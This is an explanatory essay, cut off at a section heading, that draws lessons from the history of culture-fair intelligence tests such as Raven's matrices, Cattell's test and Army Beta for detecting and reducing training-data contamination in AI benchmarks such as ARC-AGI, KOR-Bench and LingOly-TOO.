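# Lessons from culture-fair testing for building contamination-resistant AI evaluations

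## The problem shared by intelligence tests and AI benchmarks

A culture-fair test aims to give people of different upbringing and schooling an equal chance to show the same reasoning ability. Psychologists have worked on such tests for about a century, mostly with puzzles made of shapes, because solving these seems to depend less on schooling than working with words or sums does. AI developers face a similar problem with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, because a system may have seen those questions, or very similar ones, in its training data. The problem in both fields is prior exposure, which means anything encountered before the test that raises the score without raising the ability the tester wants to measure. Researchers call it contamination when it comes from an AI model's training data.

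The best-known puzzle in culture-fair testing is the matrix, such as a three-by-three grid of shapes in which the test taker must fill the empty bottom right cell. The top row shows a circle with one dot inside it, a square with two dots and a triangle with three. The middle row shows a square with one dot, a triangle with two and a circle with three. The bottom row shows a triangle with one dot and a circle with two. Each row uses each shape once, and the dots increase from one to three from left to right, so the answer is a square with three dots.

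Someone who has never seen such a grid has to work out that the rows matter and that shape and dots follow separate rules, while someone who has solved a hundred already knows to check the shapes and count the dots. Both pick the same square. The newcomer's answer is decent evidence of an ability to find rules in unfamiliar material. The practised solver's answer could reflect that ability, practice or both, and the examiner cannot tell which from the answer sheet.

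### Ability, exposure and error

The simplest model of the problem splits a score into parts that add up:

score = ability + effect of prior exposure + error

Error here means luck on the day, such as misreading a question or guessing correctly. In an invented example, two people take a test marked out of 100.

| | Ability | Effect of prior exposure | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 68 | 4 | 0 | 72 |
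| Ben | 56 | 18 | −2 | 72 |

They tie, though Ana's ability is 12 points higher. More testing would not help. Over many sittings, the errors would average out to zero, leaving Ana at 72 and Ben at 74, so Ben would consistently rank ahead. (This ignores anything they learn from the extra sittings.) If Ana had received the same preparation as Ben, they would average 86 and 74, and the 12-point gap would equal the gap in ability. Exposure therefore distorts a comparison only when it is unequal. An examiner can try to remove the exposure term, make it equal for everyone, or measure it and subtract it.

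The psychologist Raymond Cattell, who coined the phrase "culture-free" for his own test, worked with a longer version of this sum in 1941. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, reprints it:

P = G + dG + c + t + f + fv + e + K

P is performance on the test. G is innate endowment, dG is the development of ability through environment, and K is special abilities. The terms f and fv are fluctuations in the ability itself and in the will to apply it, and e is chance error. The term c is the closeness of a person's cultural training to the medium of the test, and t is familiarity with tests, or "test sophistication". Together, c and t make up the exposure term of the shorter model. Cattell's separation of dG from c and t matters because a good school can improve both a child's reasoning and their test-taking, and only the gain in test-taking counts as prior exposure.

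### A short history of culture-fair testing

Culture-fair testing begins with the US Army. In 1917, a committee under the psychologist Robert Yerkes began work on two group tests for recruits: Army Alpha, for men fluent in written and spoken English, and Army Beta, for the rest. *Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) reports that 483,469 men took Beta between April 1918 and January 1919. It also quotes the test's purpose, which was to give men with low scores on the verbal test "a more favorable chance to show what they can do".

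In 1938 the English psychologist John Raven published the Progressive Matrices, a test made up entirely of puzzles like the one above. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes Raven's test and Cattell's as part of a single reaction against tests that favoured Western, educated people. Both, it notes, rested on the assumption that verbal ability comes largely from education and so does not belong in a test of intelligence. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing* (Gonthier, 2022) gives the rest of the reasoning, which was that a solver's culture should make no difference because the puzzles use only elementary shapes and no words beyond the instructions.

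Cattell's "culture-free" test followed in 1940. He thought existing tests rewarded acquired skills and verbal ability, and he wanted a measure of general intelligence that was valid regardless of a person's social status, race or experience. An early trial compared American-born and immigrant children on four tests. According to Brown, Cattell's test ranked second in freedom from culture, behind the existing Arthur Performance Test.

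By 1970 Cattell's publisher had changed the test's name from "Culture Free" to "Culture Fair". *Testing with Educationally Disadvantaged Children*, Pilliner's chapter in the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Examinations at Secondary Level* (1970), lists it as "Culture Fair (formerly Culture Free)". The new name implies only that the test draws on things several cultures have in common, not that it is unaffected by upbringing.

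Meanwhile, a group at the University of Chicago had turned to social class within one country. Its test, the Davis-Eells Games, came out in 1953 after some years of work. According to Caporale (1955), in *Intelligence of Elementary Level Children of Differing Socio-Economic Status*, the test aimed to "minimize the importance of differences in cultural backgrounds". Early results were disappointing. *A comparison of Davis-Eells and Kuhlmann-Finch scores of children* reports on 194 children from well-off homes and 200 from poor ones who took both the Games and a conventional group test, and finds no support for the claim that the Davis-Eells items were culturally fairer.

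By then, other results had also cast doubt on culture-fair testing. Pilliner describes a study in which Gina Ortar gave the verbal and non-verbal halves of a standard children's intelligence test to more than 1,000 Israeli children from five backgrounds, ranging from recent immigrants to an Israel-born group of high status. The gaps between the groups were larger on the non-verbal half. Florence Goodenough and Dale Harris, who had used a drawing test across many cultures, gave up their early optimism and called the search for a culture-fair test "illusory". The psychologist Alexander Wesman called the idea of testing learning unaffected by environment "sheer nonsense". Pilliner concluded that no test would transcend cultural differences and educational inequality. That goes further than the evidence he cites, some of which shows smaller class differences on Raven's matrices than on verbal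 tests. But the original promise of culture-fair testing was no longer credible, and the later discovery of the Flynn effect, the rise in average scores from one generation to the next, did not restore it.

### What it would mean for a test to be fair

Cattell supplied the theory behind these tests in 1943, when he divided adult mental capacity into fluid and crystallized ability. Fluid ability is the general ability to perceive relations between things, new or old. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits in a particular field that people originally developed through fluid ability but can now use without insight. Vocabulary is the usual example.

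Brown shows from letters that Cattell owed much of this to the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, who had been testing patients after brain surgery. One man of 27 had an IQ of 83 before surgeons removed both his frontal lobes and 94 afterwards, and Hebb concluded that the available tests were missing something. He later suggested that people may need intellectual power to produce a superior response the first time, but not to keep producing it. For example, a newcomer uses fluid ability to solve a matrix puzzle, but someone who has already solved a hundred may rely largely on habit. The kind of ability an item (a single question or task) draws on therefore depends on who is solving it.

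What the items are there to measure is the construct, such as fluid reasoning. Nobody observes a construct directly, so psychologists state how they think an item depends on it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the textbook form:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ · ξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the score on item i, ξ (xi) is the construct, λᵢ is how strongly that score depends on the construct, αᵢ is how easy the item is at a given level of ability, and εᵢ is noise. Prior exposure can change αᵢ or λᵢ. Coaching that makes an item easier for everyone in a group raises αᵢ for that group. Memorising the answer pushes λᵢ towards zero, because strong and weak reasoners then get the item right equally often.

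The condition for a fair comparison is measurement invariance, which the statistician William Meredith defined in 1993:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Invariance holds when people of equal ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. In the invented example, if everyone at Ben's school has his preparation and everyone at Ana's school has hers, pupils with an ability of 56 will average 74 at his school and 60 at hers. That 14-point difference at equal ability violates invariance. A difference in the schools' overall averages would not be enough to show a violation, since their pupils may really differ in ability. Equal averages would not prove invariance either, because a gap in ability and an opposite gap in exposure can cancel out. Gonthier cites a detailed review of Raven's matrices that found little support for invariance between African and Western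 samples.

### How a language model meets its test questions

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers slightly after each batch of predictions. They then train it further on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on problems whose solutions a program can check. Testing is simpler. A program gives the model each benchmark item, compares the reply with the answer key, and reports the share correct. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) observes that the "reasoning" performance developers announce is often just this one figure.

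The same score model, with its terms for ability, exposure and error, applies to AI benchmarks. Exposure happens differently, however, and it helps to distinguish three levels of contamination.

| What the training data contain | Human counterpart | Does a search for matching text find it? | Does keeping the items secret prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact items | A leaked exam paper | Usually, if the data are open to inspection | Yes |
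| Near copies: rewordings, translations | Coaching on close variants of the paper | Often not | Yes, for copies that derive from the benchmark |
| The type of task | Schooling in the format | No | No |

Exact test items can leak into training data without anyone cheating. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of how to train models to reason in a language with little available text, 175 of the 450 logic items shared a run of 13 consecutive words with the training data. The test and part of the training data came from the same pool of problems, and the checking script had skipped that pool because everyone assumed it was used only for evaluation. Removing the overlapping items changed the trained models' scores by between 0.7 and 22.2 percentage points. Because the changes were so uneven, the leak could distort the models' ranking as well as their scores.

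Near copies are harder to catch. The standard check looks for shared strings of words, and *Excess Separability* (2026) cites experiments by Yang and colleagues in which reworded benchmark items passed such a check and still inflated scores. Rewording can also be unintentional. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists fragments of solutions, discussion threads and machine-written training text that can point towards an answer even after someone has deleted the question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) sorts 2,350 pairs of programming problems, each made up of a test item and an equivalent from the training data. Some were plain rewordings. In others, the test item was a special case of a more general problem in the training data. The boundary of this level is blurred, because a pupil would consider it good teaching if a tutor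 had covered the general case before a test.

Nwadike and colleagues illustrate exposure to a type of task with GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems. A model that has seen 3 such problems may have to reason its way through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may complete the next by following a familiar pattern, in something like muscle memory. Neither has seen the test item. The second model is like the practised matrix solver, and keeping test items secret does not remove its advantage, which comes from familiarity with the type of problem.

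*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) discusses a finer classification, a reporting card by Nourbakhsh and colleagues with four tiers: exact, syntactic, semantic and task-level. The syntactic and semantic tiers both count as near copies here. It adds routes that involve no copy of the item: a model may have read the source used to write the question, may have read about the outcome the question asks for, or may pick up the answer during the test. An exam candidate who already knows the novel that an unseen passage comes from has the first of these advantages.

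### Where people and models part company

People differ in their exposure to what a test covers because of where and how they grew up, which few of them chose. A model's exposure depends on what its developers chose to give it, and they usually know which benchmarks others will use to judge it. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can "buy" almost any level of skill on a known task. He traces the problem back to the 1960s, when Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric analogy puzzles from intelligence tests. Evans had worked out the abstract form of the puzzles and coded the solution, so in Chollet's view Evans passed the test, not the program. Psychologists assume that people do not practise for intelligence tests, but Chollet argues that tests for machines must use tasks that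 are new to the developers as well as to the system.

Models also differ from people in how much material they have seen. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) notes that a model's training text exceeds any person's experience by orders of magnitude. A hundred matrices is a lot of practice for a person but a trivial amount for a model. The training text includes many similar tests, along with the material from which people wrote them, and all three levels of contamination can be present at once.

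A developer can measure the effect of exposure to test items by training the same model with and without them, whereas a psychologist cannot raise the same child twice, once with coaching and once without. Sühr and colleagues count such experiments among the advantages of machine learning over psychology, along with the option of giving every model the same extra training on the test task. But outsiders rarely have the training data, as *Excess Separability* points out, let alone the means to retrain a large model.

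It is also unclear what in an AI evaluation corresponds to the person taking an intelligence test. Tests of invariance compare groups drawn from a population, but Sühr and colleagues note that the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard descend from a handful of originals. They consider it an open question whether a model is an individual, a population or something else.

### Who has drawn the parallel, and what they took from it

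The first people to connect the two fields wanted to give human intelligence tests to machines, a proposal Chollet traces to Bert Green in 1964. By 2003, according to *AI Psychometrics* (2026), Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski had turned it into a research programme called "psychometric AI". José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later proposed a "universal psychometrics" for people, animals and machines. Chollet wanted to borrow the tests' design principles rather than the tests themselves, using many varied tasks unknown in advance and explicit standards for reliability, validity and freedom from bias. His benchmark ARC looks much like Raven's matrices but avoids acquired knowledge such as language. Others doubt that even these principles carry over to AI. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023) considers the analogy that an intelligence test is to a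 human as an AI test is to an AI system, and concludes that nobody has shown that it holds.

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) compares IQ tests and machine-learning benchmarks as instruments and leaves aside whether human and machine abilities are alike. Both instruments score performance on a fixed set of tasks and often weight the results into one ranking. Both also measure what philosophers call a thick concept, since "intelligent", like "healthy", both describes and praises. Value judgements therefore enter into choices that look purely technical, such as which tasks to include and which outcomes a score should predict. The language benchmark SuperGLUE averages eight tasks into a score for general language understanding, while the later HELM includes the detection of toxic text, and its selection of tasks is openly presented as a judgement about what matters to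 society. Scores can also affect later scores. A low IQ score can send a child to a class with fewer resources, which lowers the next score, and benchmarks that suit neural networks draw money and effort to neural networks, which then do better still.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that defining intelligence requires value judgments even if one accepts *g*, the statistical factor common to many mental tests. In their view, *g* covers only the most general level of ability, and people must still draw the boundaries of the narrower abilities, which most resemble what benchmarks test. Because they see no neutral option, they recommend that benchmark makers state and document their values. Contamination is not their subject, but their argument also applies to the exposure term, since someone must decide what a test is meant to measure before anyone can call prior knowledge contamination.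 For example, knowledge of the programming language Python is part of the ability measured by a test of a coding assistant, but it is an unfair advantage in a test of reasoning about new rules.

Measurement specialists emphasize method. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo urged the field to follow psychology and infer hidden traits from patterns across many tests. Sühr and colleagues would keep psychology's statistical methods but drop its human tests, because those were calibrated on people. They also worry about comparisons between models. MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on law raises the simple average far more than extra training on chemistry, even though the difference does not reflect intelligence.

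Sühr and colleagues concede that benchmarks can rank models well. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks from scratch, the models' accuracy changed but their order held. However, Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among models that learned from the same data, just as Ana and Ben can be compared when they have had the same preparation. Competing AI companies do not train on the same data.

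## Taking learned content out of the questions

The most obvious remedy for unequal preparation among test takers is to leave out of the questions anything that only some of them have learned. Psychologists removed words first, then school knowledge, and in some tests every recognisable object, leaving little but circles, squares and dots. AI researchers have tried the same with benchmarks, but this is harder because a model's training text touches on nearly everything a question could be about.

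### Four tests and what they still required

Army Beta, the US Army's test for recruits who were not fluent in English, did not even use spoken instructions. An examiner and a demonstrator at a blackboard mimed each task. The recruits then traced paths through mazes, counted the cubes in drawings of stacked blocks, continued rows of Xs and Os and matched digits to symbols. In one part they drew in whatever was missing from a picture, such as the horn of a phonograph, which they could do without English but not without having seen a phonograph. They also had to be comfortable with a pencil and understand that speed counted, since each part lasted only a few minutes.

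The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked Beta on such grounds in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). Warne and colleagues, who gave Beta to a modern sample, think Gould was largely wrong. They judge the content, instructions and time limits appropriate for the recruits of the day, and conclude that the test can still measure intelligence to some degree a century later. This is good evidence that Beta measured something, but weaker evidence that it was fair, because a test can rank men who grew up with pencils and phonographs quite well and still underrate a man who did not.

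Raven's matrices replaced objects with abstract patterns. The children's version, the Coloured Progressive Matrices, has 36 puzzles in three sets. For each puzzle, the child picks one of six pieces to complete a pattern. The child can answer by pointing, so the test doesn't require a pencil either. But someone still has to explain the task in words, and the child has to accept that the marks on a flat page are a problem to solve and that exactly one piece solves it.

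Only one of the four parts of Cattell's test used matrices, at least in the versions for older children and adults. In the other three, people continue a series of drawings, pick the odd one out, or find a design that meets a condition, such as one where a dot could sit inside both a circle and a square but outside a triangle. This mixture limits the benefit of practising matrices to a quarter of the test. But Cattell kept strict time limits, which favour people who are used to working under time pressure.

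For the Davis-Eells Games, the Chicago group wanted material that was equally familiar to everyone, rather than equally strange, as Cattell and Raven did. They removed reading and schoolwork but kept familiar objects, using cartoon-like drawings of children in everyday situations and having the teacher read the questions aloud. They had to assume that rich and poor children knew the same everyday scenes and drew the same conclusions from them.

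If reading and schoolwork had been lowering poor children's scores, removing that content from the test should have helped those children most. The trial comparing the Games with a conventional group test did not show this effect. *A comparison of Davis-Eells and Kuhlmann-Finch scores of children* also questioned the Chicago group's premise that average innate ability hardly differs between social classes. As with Ana's and Ben's schools, average scores alone cannot settle that question.

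### When shapes are harder than words

Removing words from a test can make it less fair. Gonthier describes several studies in which people did adequately on verbal tests but badly on supposedly culture-fair ones. Many of these used block designs, in which the test taker copies a printed pattern with coloured cubes.

In Uganda, student nurses and technical students approached verbal tests much as English students did. But they were slow with the blocks, spent a long time exploring the cubes first, and often built the pattern rotated or inverted. Waodani adults in Ecuador seemed to pick colours at random, turned the designs round, and often said the result was "the same" as the model. In Colombia, several members of an Aruaco community completed the verbal tests but could not draw anything or arrange the blocks. The researchers there called their own visual tests "frankly inappropriate".

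The Ghanaian results are more mixed. Teenagers there stacked the blocks into towers and solved mazes far more slowly than English-speaking pupils of lower ability. But on Raven's matrices they came fairly close to an English sample after considerable time to get used to the test. Gonthier reports matrix scores for only this one of the four studies, and it is the weakest evidence against the test format. The evidence from blocks and drawing shows that a test without words can be very unfair, but Gonthier's case against matrices depends more on an analysis of how people solve them.

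That analysis starts from a survey of how people in different cultures handle visual material. In one Ethiopian study, Me'en participants given pictures on paper sniffed the paper, crumpled it and chewed bits of it, yet they recognised pictures printed on cloth. Such responses to the medium itself are rare now, but other differences are common. Readers of Arabic and Hebrew tend to scan an image from right to left, and people who cannot read may not scan it in rows at all. In some places people tend to see a complex figure as a whole and attach little importance to its parts or orientation.

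Language also matters, even in a test without words. When researchers studied them, the Himba of Namibia had no words for circle, square or triangle, and the Temne of Sierra Leone used one word for squares, rectangles and cubes. People find it easier to remember and sort shapes that have names. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, locate things by compass direction and have no words for left and right as relations between objects. They may describe a dot as north of a square, so turning the test sheet changes their description of the puzzle. Conventions for showing movement, depth and time also vary. In South Africa, fewer than half of one group of Bantu participants understood movement lines as the artist intended, and many saw a snake, or a trail of blood or water. Even abstract shapes can have cultural associations, as with a figure in the Coloured Progressive Matrices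 that looks to French children like the fleur-de-lys, the emblem of France's former kings.

Gonthier then examines these differences at each of seven steps in solving a matrix. The steps are based on an older account that Patricia Carpenter and colleagues built from eye movements, spoken reports and computer simulations. The middle column of the table below applies each step to the earlier example matrix of shapes and dots.

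| Step | In the example matrix | Where upbringing can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explore the grid | Look along the top row, then the next | Scanning from the right, or in no fixed order |
| 2. Split a cell into parts | See a circle and a dot | Seeing one undivided figure |
| 3. Note the features of each part | "Circle", "one dot" | No separate name for a shape; little interest in exact number |
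| 4. Match parts across cells | Match dots with dots | Matching different shapes because they share a name |
| 5. Compare the matched parts | One dot here, two there | Treating a visible difference as irrelevant |
| 6. Find the rule and try it on other rows | One more dot at each step | Not reading a row as a sequence |
| 7. Construct and choose the answer | A square with three dots | An eye-catching wrong option; unfamiliar ways of marking an answer |

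A test with no written words can still depend on the words a solver knows, because solvers use names at almost every step. Carpenter's solvers talked their way through the puzzles ("there's diamond, square, triangle"), and children filmed in Central Africa while solving Raven's matrices muttered to themselves, mostly in a mixture of English and their own language.

Familiarity can also favour people outside the West. Zambian children who often made models out of wire did much better than English children when they could answer using wire. Maori men scored almost a full standard deviation above Western controls on a block design task. Gonthier attributes this to their familiarity with tukutuku panels, a traditional art form similar to the task. These reversals are hard to explain if the tests measure only a general ability to reason about shapes.

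The review cannot give the size of each effect. Gonthier says nobody has measured how many points a person loses by lacking a word for "triangle" or never having seen a grid of pictures. The seven steps show where culture could alter a score, but finding out by how much requires experiments.

### The case for keeping matrices

Defenders of matrices, among them the psychologist Arthur Jensen and Raven's own successors, argue that the puzzles depend less on culture than other tests do, so they do not need to show that the puzzles are free of it. A matrix requires only a few shapes and the idea of a row, far less than the whole language needed for a vocabulary test. Matrices are also among the best measures of fluid reasoning, at least in educated groups, as Gonthier accepts.

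Much of this disagreement depends on what the matrix test is being compared with. For someone who speaks no English, a matrix is clearly better than an English vocabulary test. But examiners can translate a verbal test or use an interpreter, and they rarely adapt the layout of a matrix, so a well-adapted verbal test may be fairer. Gonthier expects smaller distortions within a country than between countries, though still some, because children of different backgrounds in the same country have mostly seen comic strips and know what a triangle is. Arabic versions of Raven's test sometimes reverse the puzzles to run from right to left, which addresses reading direction but not the other problems.

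The effects can be large even within one country. Vogelzang, Wigdorowitz and Tsimpli (2026), in *Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India*, examined the scores of 1,752 children aged 8 to 11 at free government schools in Delhi, Hyderabad and Patna. Testers interpret a child's number of right answers by comparing it with norms, the scores of a reference group of the same age. The published Indian norms came from 338 children, all at private schools, and 94.1% of their parents had a diploma or degree. Against those norms, 78.5% of the government-school children fell in the bottom tenth, with an IQ of 80 or less.

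Their raw scores, by contrast, formed an ordinary bell shape around an average of about 18 out of 36, so the puzzles did separate stronger from weaker solvers. Most of this information was lost when the raw scores were converted using the old norms. An 11-year-old with 16 right answers and another with 10 both scored below 60, the lowest category. Under the new norms that Vogelzang and colleagues calculated from the government-school sample, the child with 16 scores 95, a little below average, and the child with 10 scores 80.

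The new norms leave the questions unchanged but compare children with others from similar schools, which makes prior exposure roughly equal. This is sensible for finding a child who needs help. But because the norms set the average at 100, we cannot tell from them how much of the gap between government and private schools comes from unfamiliarity with puzzles and how much from reasoning that better schooling has developed. Vogelzang and colleagues attribute the gap to the test and its cultural fit, though they still want to keep the test. They point out that among similar children, scores correlated with those on a working-memory task, but the correlation was only 0.27. They also recommend describing the result as visuo-spatial reasoning instead of intelligence, a narrower claim that the evidence supports better.

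### Core Knowledge and the rules of ARC-AGI

Chollet's benchmark ARC, now called ARC-AGI, applies the idea behind these tests to machines. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns each input into its output. In an invented example, every input shows some coloured blocks floating above a grey line, and every output shows the same blocks resting on it. The solver must then produce the whole output grid for a new input. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that a solver gets two attempts and no credit for a nearly correct grid. They describe the benchmark as a "culture-fair" test on which people and machines can compete on equal terms.

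Even this small example requires some knowledge. The solver has to see a patch of colour as an object and find it natural for the object to fall. Chollet restricted such assumptions, rather than trying to remove them, to Core Knowledge, a set of basic notions that, according to the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, people have from early childhood. They include the idea that objects persist and move as wholes, a sense of number, simple geometry such as symmetry and containment, and the recognition that some things act with a purpose. A task may use any of these notions but nothing that people learn later. This rule is more useful to a test maker than a promise to remove all culture, because a reviewer can check each task against a short list.

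The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, made the list stricter for its newest version, a collection of small games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that no game may contain letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as a key or a flower, or cultural conventions such as green for "go". Each game must also differ from existing video games and from the others in the collection. The designers treat two games as probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions placed end to end. Players see only a four-character code for each game, because its working title might hint at the goal.

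These precautions deal with several of the problems in Gonthier's survey. A green square that means "go" has the same kind of flaw as a figure that looks like a fleur-de-lys. Core Knowledge itself is less certain to be shared by everyone. Gonthier cites evidence that infants show no preference for regular over irregular shapes, that speakers of some Mayan languages treat mirror images as identical, and that some Amazonian peoples have few number words and do poorly at matching quantities. These findings do not refute Spelke's claim, which concerns intuitions rather than vocabulary, but they make it risky to assume that symmetry or exact counting is equally obvious to everyone.

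The Foundation tested its games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Each game had ten testers, and at least two had to finish it on their own. This shows that some people used to screens can solve the games without preparation. That is enough for comparing AI systems with such people, but it would be poor evidence about Waodani adults.

Restricting a test for people to Core Knowledge removes knowledge that some of them lack. For a language model, the restriction serves to remove an advantage, because the model has usually been trained on far more text than any person it is compared with has read. The model may also lack the years of handling objects that every child has, and no rule about content can make up for that.

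### Invented rules and disguised languages

Colour grids measure only one kind of reasoning. Much of what people want from a language model involves text, and text is full of content the model has already learned. Benchmark makers mainly get round this by giving the model rules that nobody has used before or by disguising a real problem.

For *KOR-Bench*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) invented 125 rules and wrote ten questions for each. Some rules define a new arithmetic symbol to use in calculations, while others alter a cipher, a logical system or a pencil puzzle. The model reads the rule together with the question, so it doesn't need to have learned the rule beforehand. It still needs ordinary knowledge, such as how to multiply when a new operator is built from multiplication. Ma and colleagues accept this. They aim for questions in which background knowledge may help the model carry out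 the rule but cannot replace the rule.

They checked by giving models the questions without the rules. The models often failed, as they should if the rules contain the necessary information. With the rules, the best score in 2024 was 72.9%, by OpenAI's o1-preview, and GPT-4o reached 58.0%. The gap was much wider on ciphers, which require many steps in the right order, with o1-preview at 82.8% and GPT-4o at 42.8%. These figures are two years old and are weak evidence about current models, but the pattern is what one would expect of a test that rewards working through a procedure.

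One group of KOR-Bench questions puts the rule in conflict with what a model has already learned. Each describes a fictional world in which the true answer differs from the one in real life, and the scoring separately counts how often a model gives the real-life answer. For o1-preview the rate was 5.2%, while for some small models without chat training it was more than a third. This count is useful because it shows why the model got the question wrong. However, the worlds come from 25 existing films, series, games and anime, and a model that has read about them may know how they work without the description. A world that nobody has written about would be safer. *SynthWorlds* builds two sets of documents with the same connections between facts, one about real things and one about invented things, so that a model's memory can help only with the real set.

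Disguising questions has a longer history in language puzzles. In a Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, contestants see a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, work out the grammar, and translate some more. The puzzles need no outside knowledge as long as the contestant does not speak the language, but a model may well have learned it. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore took 82 problems from the UK competition, removed the names of the languages, and replaced letters with others according to rules that keep the puzzles solvable.

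The replacement needs expert care. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. Swapping the vowels at random would destroy this pattern and therefore the puzzle. The authors wrote separate rules for each problem. The rules for this one allowed pairs of vowels to swap with other pairs but kept each pair together. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still led to the answers.

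Scores fell when the languages were disguised. The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems, but the highest score on the disguised ones was 0.48, by GPT-5. The drop was largest for widely spoken languages, averaging 0.59 across all the models tested for a Japanese problem and 0.57 for an Italian one. Having seen the problems before does not seem to be the main reason, because five problems that the competition had not yet published showed a similar drop. The models had already learned the languages, and GPT-4o could still translate "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh after the essential examples were removed.

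Part of the drop may occur because odd spelling could make a puzzle harder to read even for someone who doesn't know the language. To test this, Khouja and colleagues randomly gave 172 people either original or disguised versions of six easier problems. People scored 5.7 percentage points lower on the disguised versions, although few of them could have known the languages. On the same problems, the models' scores fell by 8.6 points on average, but those trained to reason at length lost only 5.8, about as much as the people did. The drop on these problems is therefore not evidence that the stronger models had an unfair advantage. The large losses on Japanese and Italian are better evidence, because awkward spelling alone probably would not lower scores most in the languages with the most speakers.

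This design measures the effect of prior exposure, whereas KOR-Bench is meant to remove it. The original and disguised problems require the same reasoning, so the difference in scores estimates how much stored knowledge helps, after allowing for the difficulty the disguise itself adds. Few tests for people can do this, because psychologists cannot easily make familiar shapes unfamiliar to a child while leaving the puzzle intact.

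Another check is whether a puzzle needs all the information it supplies. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removes single examples from language puzzles and records which questions depend on them. If a model still answers a question correctly without an example that the solution requires, it must be using something other than the reasoning the puzzle was meant to test.

### When the answer options give the answer away

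A puzzle made only of abstract shapes can still reveal its answer through the way it was built. The best-known case is RAVEN, a collection of 70,000 computer-generated matrices published in 2019 for training and testing neural networks. Each matrix comes with eight possible answers. The program made each of the seven wrong ones by changing a single feature of the right answer, such as its shape, size or colour.

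In the example matrix, the correct answer is a square with three dots. Changing one feature at a time might produce a square with two dots, a square with one, a circle with three and a triangle with three as the wrong options. Among all five options, square is the most common shape and three is the most common number of dots, and only the correct answer has both. Anyone who notices this can pick the correct answer without seeing the matrix.

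Neural networks learned the same shortcut. Researchers trained networks on the answer options alone, without the matrices, and the networks chose correctly far more often than the one time in eight expected from guessing. Such a network has learned nothing about the rules in the grid, only how the program makes wrong answers, which is useless anywhere else. Later versions of the dataset vary the wrong answers so that no feature of the right one stands out.

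People use cruder versions of this trick. Gonthier notes that a solver can skip most of the seven steps by eliminating unlikely options, or by choosing the piece that looks most like its neighbours. Matrix tests can therefore overestimate people's reasoning too, but people rarely see enough puzzles from one source to learn its author's habits, unlike a network trained on tens of thousands.

Researchers can check for this fault with little effort by hiding the question and testing whether a solver can still beat chance using only the options. ARC-AGI avoids the fault by offering no options and requiring the solver to fill in every cell. The drawback is that a solver who finds the rule but gets one cell wrong scores the same as one who found nothing.

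### A grid turned into text

A person sees an ARC-AGI grid as a picture, but language models have usually received it as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. This changes the task in ways that have little to do with the rule. Two cells that touch vertically in a picture 30 cells wide have 29 other digits between them in the text, so a model has to piece together a shape that a person sees at a glance. The digits also have numerical meanings that the colours lack. Because green is written as 3 and magenta as 6, a model may treat magenta as double green, where a person would see only two colours. Encoding the grid as digits therefore brings numbers back into the test, even if the designer kept them out of the picture.

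The Zambian children who did better with wire than with a pencil had a similar problem, because the medium affected how well they could show what they knew. It is uncertain how much format holds models back. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation argues that format is not what limits the strongest models. Its main example is a variant of one game in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations and carries out its moves. The model could evidently read that game well enough once it had the right strategy. On another game it scored 0% both with and without the harness, so the example does not rule out trouble reading other games.

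Text can also help a model that has seen the format before. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older grid tasks, the prompt gave only digits and mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. Yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", using the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those digits. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the same model had solved more than 96% of the tasks in the first version by early 2026. The Foundation concludes that ARC data were well represented in the model's training, and suspects that leading models have also trained on many similar tasks. Strict rules about content do not prevent this, because a grid with no letters, pictures or conventions still has a recognisable format.

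## How familiarity with the format raises scores

Practice can raise scores even on a test made entirely of new questions, because questions of the same type share a layout, a set of rules and some strategies that tend to work. For example, a routine learned by practising matrix puzzles works just as well when the shapes in the puzzles are changed to stars and stripes. The largest recorded rises in test scores are on tests of this kind, between whole populations tested decades apart.

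### Rising scores on tests meant to be free of culture

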